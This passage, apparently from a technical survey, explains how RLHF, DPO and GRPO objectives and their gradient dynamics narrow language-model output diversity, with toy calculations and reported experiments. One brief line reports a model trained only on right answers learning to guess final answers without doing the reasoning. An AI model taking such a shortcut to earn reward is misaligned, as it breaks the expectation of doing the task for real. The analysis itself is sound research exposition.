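| β | A's share, reverse KL | A's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 94% |
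| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |

The direction of the KL divergence matters more than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest. At β = 0.01, answer B has a 1.2% probability under forward KL, enough to appear in a large batch of samples, but less than one chance in 10¹⁷ under reverse KL. They are right, though, that changing the direction doesn't remove the problem, since both targets narrow as β falls and both keep the reference model's ratio when rewards are equal.

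The experiments in *Beyond Mode Collapse* don't settle the dispute. The paper's method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The added term pulls the model's relative probabilities within the group toward proportions set by exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles such as route planning, the Quality Ratio, which measures how good the solutions are but not how varied, rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. The added term changes both the target and the divergence, and it uses squared error instead of forward KL to keep training stable, so any of these changes could account for the gain.

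### What a training run reaches

These formulas all describe the best possible model, but a training run may stop well short of that model or converge to a different one. The gap is easiest to see when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with binary rewards, the optimum approaches a "filtered model" as β shrinks: the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its right answers unchanged. In theory, then, a tiny β reduces variety only by removing wrong answers. Dymetman argues that real models collapse because they can't represent the filtered model, while a model that repeats one right answer is easy to represent.

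His demonstration uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model predicts the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't compare the first and last tokens directly. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them.

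Dymetman points out that the same restricted model can get much closer to the filtered model if training minimises the forward KL from the filtered model instead. But that version kept its variety by continuing to produce mostly invalid sequences. Only about 39% were valid, compared with 35% before training.

A second result may matter more for large language models, which are far less restricted than this. When Dymetman let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient training from the base model at small β still collapsed. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which shows that it depended on the path training took as well as on the objective.

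Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism for this. They study a model that chooses directly among outcomes and trains on expected reward alone. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then during training

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

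Two right answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p and so grows faster. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 30% for one right answer, 20% for another and 50% for a wrong one. The right answers are then split 60–40, and the filtered model would keep that split. Under the equation, the split widens to about 83–17 by the time the model is right 99% of the time, and to about 93–7 at 99.9%.

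This mechanism is real, but a training run can end long before it produces full collapse. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say the ratios diverge exponentially. In this example, though, the drift slows as accuracy rises, because the advantage of a right answer shrinks toward zero. A KL penalty would also pull the split back toward the reference model's. The last stage of Olmo 3 training, which has no KL penalty, barely changed variety on average, although the Instruct line lost a good deal of variety on school maths.

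A developer can check how close a training run is to the objective's optimum by taking prompts with two short acceptable answers, computing the exact probability of each answer before and after training, and scoring both with the reward model. At the optimum, the log-odds between the two answers should have changed by the reward gap divided by β. For a 60% preference and β = 0.1, the predicted change is about 4. If the measured change is 1, the run is far from its optimum, and the number of training steps probably affects variety more than β does. If the log-odds between answers with equal rewards have changed, the optimum can't explain it, and the training path is a more likely cause.

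### Changing the objective

The main problem is the exponent 1/β when rewards are graded, as reward-model scores are, and the ratio inherited from the reference model when rewards are pass-or-fail. Changes to the objective address one of these two problems.

**A larger β** lowers the exponent. For the 60% preference, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 reduces A's share at the optimum from 99.97% to 88%. However, the model also gains less reward and keeps more of the reference model's faults, including any narrowness from SFT. Developers can test the effect by training at several values of β and plotting per-prompt variety against quality. Variety may not increase, since Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced both variety and quality.

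When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a larger β increases the share of wrong answers without changing the relative probabilities of the right ones. For 90% of answers to be correct at the optimum, Dymetman's formulas give a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore leads to different accuracy on prompts where the reference model's accuracy differs.

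**Separate weights for entropy and closeness** are the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, under the name Soft Preference Learning. They give the entropy its own weight α and leave β on the cross-entropy, so the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y) / α)

With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the 60% preference for A leads the model to output A 88% of the time. Raising α to 1 lowers that to 60%. The ratio α/β acts like a sampling temperature for whole answers, whereas ordinary temperature changes each token's probabilities separately, and raising it soon produces gibberish.

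Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. In all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, the method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature, and in six it also beat the other sampling methods they tried. On the hardest school-maths problems, it beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO was better on easy and medium problems.

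The drawback is that the exponent β/α flattens all of the reference model's probabilities. If a clean sentence is 1,000 times as likely as a garbled one under the reference model, it becomes only about twice as likely at α/β = 10. Quality declined at high α/β, though Slocum and colleagues report that the answers never became mostly nonsense. A developer can check for this decline by raising α in steps and reading samples at each one.

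Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, maximise **entropy under a quality constraint**, which requires the average reward to be at least what RLHF would reach. The solution is proportional to exp(λ · r(y)), with no reference model, where λ is set so that the constraint holds. A variant also limits the KL divergence. The RLHF optimum satisfies the constraint too, so the exact solution has at least as much entropy as that optimum.

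In the preference-pair experiments, however, Pan and colleagues fixed λ at 250 instead of solving for it. At that value, the two-answer optimum is even more lopsided than at β = 0.01, the setting of their RLHF baseline. They still report more varied answers than that baseline on all four models they trained, with no loss of quality. Removing the reference model could explain the added variety, or the runs may have stopped far from the optimum, since they made one pass over the data at a low learning rate.

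The variant with a KL limit has algebraically the same loss on preference pairs as Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01. Pan and colleagues found Soft Preference Learning unstable, and on one Llama model it gave the least varied answers of all. Because the two losses have the same form, the difference in results must come from the settings or from chance. The version without a reference model saves memory but removes a check on reward-model errors, so the test should include human ratings as well as reward scores.

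Sinha and colleagues cancel the advantage of common answers with **inverse probability scaling**, which divides each answer's reward by that answer's frequency in the sampled group. A floor on the frequency prevents extreme values. If 12 of 16 samples give one right answer and 4 give another, each of the 4 gets three times the reward of each of the 12. Training then converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

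Reward scaling was tested on three kinds of puzzle, each with a known, finite set of valid answers. GRPO models found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers, and models with scaled rewards found 44%, 90% and 61%. The result depends heavily on settings. On the first kind of puzzle, the share found ranged from 18% to 44% across different group sizes and floors, and the 44% reported here is the best of those results.

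The method needs outcomes that a program can count. If all 16 stories in a group are different, each has a frequency of 1/16 and the scaling changes nothing, so a developer would first have to group the stories by meaning. The method also works poorly with reward-model scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the preferences unchanged but alters the proportions. Even with well-defined rewards, many poor answers can outweigh a good one. For example, 100 answers with a reward of 0.1 each would together get 91% of the probability, leaving 9% for a single answer with a reward of 1.

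**Rewards adjusted for the reference model** are the solution of GX-Chen and colleagues. Their method sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The bonus exactly offsets an answer's lower reference probability, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without lower quality, both for language models and for models that design molecules. The risk is that a bad answer passes the threshold by mistake, because the lower its reference probability, the larger its bonus. Before using the method, a developer should read the least likely answers above the threshold. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) takes a milder approach to the same problem. It keeps the KL penalty but reshapes the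 reference model's probabilities at points where several lines of reasoning look plausible.

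## What positive and negative updates do to the probabilities

The optimum of a training objective depends on the rewards and the reference model, but a model moves toward it through many updates, each of which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. A negative update can spread probability across more outputs or concentrate it on fewer, depending mostly on how likely the penalized output already was. The arithmetic for a single token shows why.

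### One step on four tokens

Before it assigns probabilities, a language model computes a raw score for every possible next token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The log-probability of a particular token t is then zₜ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative is 1 − pₜ with respect to the token's own logit, and −pᵢ with respect to the logit of any other token i. One step of size s along this gradient makes these changes:

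| | Logit of token t | Logit of every other token i |
|---|---|---|
| Positive update on t | + s(1 − pₜ) | − s·pᵢ |
| Negative update on t | − s(1 − pₜ) | + s·pᵢ |

A negative update therefore raises the logit of every other token, and the more likely the token, the larger the increase. Suppose the next token can be A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and one step of size 1 acts directly on the logits. The last column below is the exponential of the entropy, which is an effective number like the Vendi Score.

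| Update | A | B | C | D | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 2.5 |
| Raise A | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.008 | 2.1 |
| Raise D | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 3.0 |
| Lower A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 2.8 |
| Lower B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Lower C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 2.0 |
| Lower D | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 2.2 |

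Raising the top token's probability narrows the distribution, and so does lowering the probability of any of the other three tokens. Lowering the top token's probability widens the distribution.

A small step that lowers the probability of token t widens the distribution only when pₜ(log pₜ + H) is greater than Σ pᵢ²(log pᵢ + H), where H is the entropy. The sum is never negative, but the left side is negative whenever pₜ is below exp(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of tokens. A small step that lowers a token already below this threshold therefore always narrows the distribution. Here the threshold is 1/2.54, or about 0.39, and only A is above it.

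### The squeezing effect

When the step lowers D, A's probability rises by 0.083, but D's falls by less than 0.008. The other 91% of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. B and C lose probability even though their logits rise by 0.30 and 0.09, because A's logit rises by 0.60 and the probabilities must add up to one. When the step lowers B instead, A gains more, and 91% of that gain comes from B.

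Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that a negative update always lowers the probability of its target and always raises that of the most likely other option. They also describe several trends that usually hold but aren't guaranteed. Among the other options, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked, and the options that lose probability along with the target lose more when the target was unlikely to begin with. In the example, C loses 19% of its probability when the step lowers B and 32% when it lowers D.

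Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains this intuitively. The probability of D is a fraction, and an update can shrink it by reducing the numerator or increasing the denominator. The top token contributes most to the denominator, so raising its logit is the most effective way to increase the denominator.

Ren and Sutherland also ran a simulation with 50 options. When all 50 were about equally likely, a negative update on one option spread the probability it lost evenly over the rest. When the probability was concentrated on a handful of options, a negative update on the most likely one moved probability to the other likely ones and left the rest almost unchanged. But a negative update on an option with a probability of about 0.00001 sharply raised the top option and lowered all the others, including the other likely ones. The pattern was stronger with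 1,000 options, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger than that.

### The DPO gradient

DPO makes a positive and a negative update for each preference pair. Write m for the margin, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. It is β times the gain in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out of the gradient:

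gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−m) · [gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) − gradient of log π(y⁻ | x)]

Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, both with weight β · σ(−m). At the start, m is 0 and the weight is β/2. As the model separates the two answers, m grows and the weight falls, reaching about 0.05β at m = 3.

The weight depends on how far the model has separated the pair since training began, not on how likely the rejected answer is. A rejected answer that the model almost never produces starts with the same weight as one it produces often. The weight can also fall slowly. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one to grow by a factor of about 10¹³.

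Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, similarly argue that DPO's own weight doesn't reduce the force of moderately easy negatives enough. Their method, for models that handle images and text, multiplies the rejected answer's term by a second weight, which shrinks toward zero as the model's average log-probability per token on that answer falls. Their tests mostly measured the accuracy of captions and answers, so they provide little evidence about variety.

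### What happens in language models

To look for squeezing in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. During training, they measured the log-probability of many possible answers to 500 of the prompts, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and strings of random words.

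During SFT, the chosen answers steadily became more probable. During DPO, they soon lost probability, as did almost everything else Ren and Sutherland tracked, but the rejected answers fell faster, so the margin kept growing. The lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in a chosen answer, Ren and Sutherland found the token with the highest probability at that point in training, then summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). A longer round of SFT before DPO made the other answers fall faster. This fits the theory, because SFT on the chosen answers leaves a more peaked distribution in which the rejected answers are less probable.

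In these measurements, the next-token distributions became more peaked along the text of the chosen answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO, but they did not measure the variety of generated answers. To test whether squeezing is linked to templated answers, a developer would need to measure the diversity of answers to each prompt at the same checkpoints.

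Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likely enough that the later negative updates act on a peak in the model's probability distribution, though it also teaches the model to write the worse answers. They tested it on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, comparing its answers to about 1,000 questions with those of a model that had ordinary SFT. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model trained on both answers.

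| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The margin of error is about 3 points, so the second judge's ratings showed no clear benefit after two epochs. The comparison also excluded answers that had degenerated into repetition, which Ren and Sutherland say were less common with their method.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) tested the remedy on a smaller model, Pythia-410M, with less success. The paper also tested a gate that reduces the rejected answer's term in the loss once that answer has become unlikely. The table shows the average change in log-probability since SFT.

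| Method | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | −12.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Training on both answers beforehand reduced the damage to unrelated answers by about a quarter but did not reduce the damage to the chosen ones. A fall of 12 in log-probability means a chosen answer became over 100,000 times less likely. With the gate, the chosen answers became slightly more likely, and the probability of the unrelated ones barely fell. The gate also reduced the margin from 14.5 to 8.5, so a developer who monitored only the margin would have judged the gate a failure. These figures come from one small model and, like those of Ren and Sutherland, describe probabilities rather than the variety of samples.

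### When the chosen answer loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the preference loss. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

The four-token example can't produce this effect when both answers follow the same text. If the chosen and rejected answers are single tokens, the changes to all the other logits cancel. The chosen token's logit goes up and the rejected token's goes down, so the chosen token must become more probable. Squeezing disappears too, because the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but expect squeezing to dominate when the preceding texts differ. In full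 answers, the preceding texts usually differ after the first word where the chosen and rejected answers disagree.

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one prompt and single-token answers. After a short round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO to prefer one word to another in response to a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as a lower-case "yes".

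The toy example leaves out the cause, which is that a language model can't set each logit freely. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and gets each token's logit by taking the dot product of this embedding and the token's own list. When the embedding changes, the logits of tokens with similar lists move together. DPO shifts the embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list, a direction that can point away from both lists.

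A made-up example with one number per token shows how this happens. Give "Yes" a value of 1, "No" a value of −1 and "Never" a value of −2, and let each logit be that value times the hidden embedding, plus a constant. The chosen value minus the rejected one is −1 − (−2) = 1, so preferring "No" to "Never" increases the hidden embedding. If it increases by 1, the logits change by +1, −1 and −2:

| | Yes | No | Never |
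|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| After | 46% | 53% | 1% |

"No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the preference loss has fallen. But most of the lost probability has gone to "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). They add up the hidden embeddings along each answer, giving S⁺ for the chosen answer and S⁻ for the rejected one, and compute

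CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

where the dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. A high score means that the model represents the two answers in similar ways. The team sorted the pairs in a dataset by this score, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers fell, while in the lowest-scoring groups they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

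*DPO-Shift* (2025) also links the fall to similar answers, and reports it on test data. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes a different explanation to later work by Rafailov and colleagues, in which the fall is inevitable. If the chosen answers were typical samples from the reference model, the average of log(π / π₀) over them would be minus a KL divergence, so it couldn't be positive. The argument holds for such samples, but the chosen answers in a preference dataset are selected, and often come from sources other than the reference model. The groups in which chosen answers became more probable show that the fall is avoidable.

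Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and shifted probability to compliant answers. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Pairs that differ only in an unwanted phrase carry the same risk, so their CHES scores are worth checking before training.

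### Why a model's own samples are gentler negatives

A fixed dataset lowers its rejected answers again on every pass, whatever the model now thinks of them. In the four-token example, repeating the same negative update gives these results:

| Steps | Lowering A each time: A / B | Effective number | Lowering D each time: A / D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% / 30% | 2.5 | 60% / 1% | 2.5 |
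| 1 | 44% / 44% | 2.8 | 68% / 0.2% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 23% / 64% | 2.5 | 78% / 0.05% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7% / 83% | 1.8 | 86% / 0.01% | 1.6 |

Lowering A widens the distribution only once. By the third step, A has little probability left, and the update mainly raises B's. The same negative example can therefore widen the distribution early in training and narrow it later. Lowering D narrows the distribution from the start. After five steps, A's probability is 97%, even though D's was never above 1%.

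On-policy training can penalize a token only when the model samples it. For a penalty on token t alone, the average change to another token's logit is therefore s·pₜ·pᵢ instead of s·pᵢ. For D, the average step is 100 times smaller, and A moves from 60% to only 60.1%. Each penalty also delays the next one by making the token less likely to be sampled. After one full step on D, the model would sample D about once in 430 draws, and after two steps, about once in 2,000. With no other updates, five penalties would take about 78,000 draws on average, while training on a fixed dataset applies them in five passes.

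If every on-policy sample received the same penalty, the average change in each token's logit would be zero, because penalties on that token would lower it exactly as much as penalties on other tokens would raise it. On-policy negatives therefore change the distribution on average only when some samples receive larger penalties than others.

Gentler updates can still narrow the distribution. If only the model's samples of B are penalised, the average step raises A from 60% to 68%. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same product of probabilities and emphasises the factor pᵢ, which gives the dominant token the largest boost. Its conclusion that negative feedback drives a model toward irreversible collapse is too general, because it fails when the penalised token is the dominant one. The factor pₜ also makes the penalty fade as the model stops producing the error.

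Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also limits on-policy reinforcement learning once the distribution has become peaked. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with GRPO, tested it every 100 steps on competition problems, and found that its pass@128 did not keep rising. They also alternated reinforcement learning with a stage that trains the model to reproduce its earlier samples, favouring the less likely ones. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 10 points higher on pass@128 than with GRPO on one benchmark. Both results fit their explanation, but neither isolates the effect of negative updates. Positive updates on common right answers could also have narrowed the model's distribution, as Sinha and colleagues describe.

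Squeezing can also occur in on-policy training when answers are long. A failed answer of 1,000 tokens may contain ten tokens that each had a 1% probability, and the penalty on the answer lowers them along with the rest. Such tokens are rare, so their average effect is small, but each update to one is as large as it would be with a fixed dataset. Developers also often reuse a batch of samples for several updates, and after the first update the samples are slightly off-policy.

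Ren and Sutherland's experiments support the off-policy half of the comparison much better than the on-policy half. They tracked probabilities only with fixed datasets, because on-policy answers change throughout training and are harder to follow. They cite earlier findings that on-policy DPO often performs better, but suspect that reduced squeezing is only part of the reason. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled the preference pairs from each model before training, and DPO still moved probability to the wrong responses, so using a model's own answers is not enough to prevent this.

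### What four tokens leave out

In the toy example, an update affects a single next-token choice. In a real model, the same weights produce every token of every answer, so an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Ren and Sutherland write the change in one answer's log-probability as a product of three factors: the push from the training example, the similarity between the model's representations of the two texts, and a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. During SFT, a chosen answer to one training question also became more likely as a reply to other questions. Training on one ChatGPT-written answer raised the probability of other ChatGPT answers, even when their meanings had little in common. A positive update could spread a template in this way, and a negative update could suppress useful phrases that resemble its target.

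"Likely" is also harder to define for a whole answer. A 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, even if it is typical of the model. A single rejected answer can contain tokens on both sides of the threshold. If it opens with a phrase the model often uses and later includes a rare word, the negative update spreads probability over more openings but concentrates it on fewer words at the rare word's position. A developer can detect this mixture by recording the probability of each token in the rejected answers as well as each answer's total probability.

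The toy example's step of 1 on the logits is much larger than a typical training update. With a step of 0.1, lowering D still raises A, but only from 60% to 60.9%. Over thousands of updates, a positive update on the chosen answer, a KL penalty or a later example may reverse this effect. The toy example shows which way a single negative update pushes the probabilities, but not how much variety a finished model will have.

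## Training with and without negative examples

A single negative update can widen or narrow a model's output distribution, but developers choose between whole datasets, which can contain only good answers or also include bad ones in one of several forms. In the most direct comparisons, one model learns only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, where a program can identify wrong answers.

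### What each kind of data specifies

| Training data | What the data specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers only | These answers are good | Which other answers are good, and which are bad |
| Preference pairs | One answer is better than the other | Whether either is good, and how both compare with all other answers |
| Unpaired labels | Each answer is good or bad on its own | How it compares with other answers to the same prompt |
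| Scored on-policy samples | How good each of the model's own answers is | Which part of an answer earned the score, and how good the answers are that the model never gives |

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) compares training on chosen answers alone (SFT) with training on preference pairs (DPO), using a prompt with three possible answers. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. SFT pushes the first answer toward a probability of 100%, but DPO can reach its lowest loss with 20% on the first answer, none on the second and 80% on the third, which is not in the pair. A pair therefore leaves most of the distribution undetermined, and that probability can go to good alternatives or, as in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, to bad ones.

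Developers can also make their own chosen answers by drawing N samples per prompt and training on the best. This works less well on hard prompts, because the few answers that pass a check there are more likely to have passed by mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the formula. If a fraction α of answers are right and the check accepts a fraction ε of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

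(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

When ε is 2%, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right half the time, but 66% are wrong if it is right 1% of the time. Raising N to cover harder prompts increases the number of wrong answers that are accepted.

A method called KTO uses unpaired labels, which are often easier to collect than pairs because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user is enough.

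Training on scored on-policy samples also requires a baseline to separate good samples from bad. GRPO uses the average score of the answers to the same prompt. With pass-or-fail rewards, subtracting this average never makes a right answer's update negative or a wrong answer's positive. With reward-model scores, a negative update means only that an answer scored below its group's average, so a decent answer in a strong group can get one.

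### Right answers only, or wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning on checked answers into two methods. Positive-only training raises the probability of right answers and ignores wrong ones, while negative-only training lowers the probability of wrong answers and ignores right ones. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, drawing eight answers per problem from the model as it trained. For comparison, they also ran GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which both learn from right and wrong answers. PPO is an older method that uses a second model to estimate how well each answer is going.

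They judged the results by pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in k attempts. Drawing only k answers gives a noisy estimate, so they drew n = 256 answers per problem, counted the right ones (c) and computed the chance that a random k of the 256 would include at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If only one of the 256 answers to a problem is right, that problem contributes 0.4% at k = 1, 25% at k = 64 and 100% at k = 256. To score well, a model must usually be right when k is small, but only occasionally right when k is large. The next table gives the results on MATH's test problems, in percent.

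| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |

On the first attempt, the positive-only model scored 11 points higher than the untrained model, but it fell behind between k = 2 and k = 4 attempts. After 256 attempts, it still had no right answer to 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model. Negative-only training, which never rewarded a right answer, raised the first-attempt score by 12.5 points, and the model never fell below the untrained one as k increased.

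Zhu and colleagues summarise the crossing point as k above 8, but it varies between tests. On AMC23, a set of 40 problems from a school competition, positive-only training fell behind by k = 8. On AIME 2025, a harder competition with 30 problems, it stayed within a point of the untrained model from k = 8 to k = 128. The results at k = 256 are based on very few problems. On AIME, the untrained model solved 14 of the 30, the positive-only model 13 and the negative-only model 16. On AMC23, the untrained and negative-only models solved all 40, and the positive-only model solved 37.

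The entropy of the models' predictions on the test problems followed the same order. It dropped quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the untrained model's level under negative-only training. GRPO and PPO fell in between, and entropy recovered slightly late in the PPO run. With greedy decoding, the positive-only model improved fastest at first, then levelled off while the other models overtook it.

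Zhu and colleagues combined positive and negative training by keeping the full penalty on wrong answers and multiplying the reward for right ones by 0.1. On MATH, this matched PPO's 76.6% at the first attempt and reached 96.7% within 256 attempts (k = 256). On AIME, it gave the best result at every k above 1 and solved 17 problems at k = 256. But on AMC23 it solved 39 problems at k = 256, one fewer than the untrained model. Long runs seem to need some positive weight, because negative-only training began to lose accuracy after several hundred steps and the weighted version did not.

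In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which can either write out long reasoning first ("thinking mode") or answer without it. With thinking mode on, the model already scored 94.5% on MATH. They trained it with thinking mode off. Negative-only training brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%. Positive-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. It strengthened the model's already dominant way of answering, although the model had a better one available.

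These experiments measured variety with entropy and pass@k, neither of which detects templates. A model could open every solution with the same sentence and still have a high pass@k, as long as the mathematics after it varied.

### Why two equivalent objectives gave different models

Zhu and colleagues attribute the results to the direction of each update. A positive update on one right answer makes other right answers less likely. A negative update on a wrong answer makes the alternatives more likely, and these updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

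This can't be the whole explanation, because the two objectives, as the paper defines them, differ only by a constant. Positive-only training maximises the probability of a right answer, while negative-only training minimises the probability of a wrong one, and these probabilities add up to one. With unlimited samples and a fresh batch for every update, both methods would update the model in the same direction.

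Training with negative examples can have different effects from training without them. Suppose a problem has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and one training step of size 1 changes the logits directly.

| Update | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Positive update, after sampling A | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Negative update, after sampling C | 46.5% | 46.5% | 7% |

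Positive-only training updates the model when it draws A (40% of the time) or B (40%), and does nothing when it draws C. Averaged over all draws, the logits of A and B each rise by 0.08 and that of C falls by 0.16. Negative-only training updates the model only on the 20% of draws that give C, and its average changes are the same. But a single positive update favours whichever right answer was drawn, which makes that answer more likely to be drawn again, and its lead tends to grow in the way Sinha and colleagues describe. Negative updates on C raise A and B equally, so neither gains a lead.

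On this account, positive-only training loses variety mainly because it follows a noisy estimate of the right direction. Zhu and colleagues sampled only eight answers per problem and made several updates from each batch, which made the estimate noisy. Other details of their training, such as a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, may also have contributed to the difference between the two methods. A developer could test the explanation by repeating the comparison with 64 answers per problem and one update per batch. If sampling noise is the cause, the gap between the methods should shrink.

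*EntroPIC* (2025) presents a proof that, with pass-or-fail rewards, positive-only training lowers entropy and negative-only training raises it. This can't hold in general when updates are averaged exactly over all the model's possible answers, because both methods then change the model in the same direction. For example, if the only right answer is already the most likely one, both lower the entropy. The proof must depend on further assumptions about which tokens the right and wrong answers contain.

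### Other models and other starting points

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on three models and reports less favourable results for negative-only training. It compares training on only right answers and training on only wrong answers with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both.

Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model on only positive or only negative examples raised the reward, but less than training on both, and negative-only training only matched DAPO at pass@32. Either method alone worsened a Qwen model that had gone through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With positive-only training, a third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess the final answer without working through the problem. With negative-only training, it eventually produced garbled characters, because the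 penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens without indicating which tokens should replace them.

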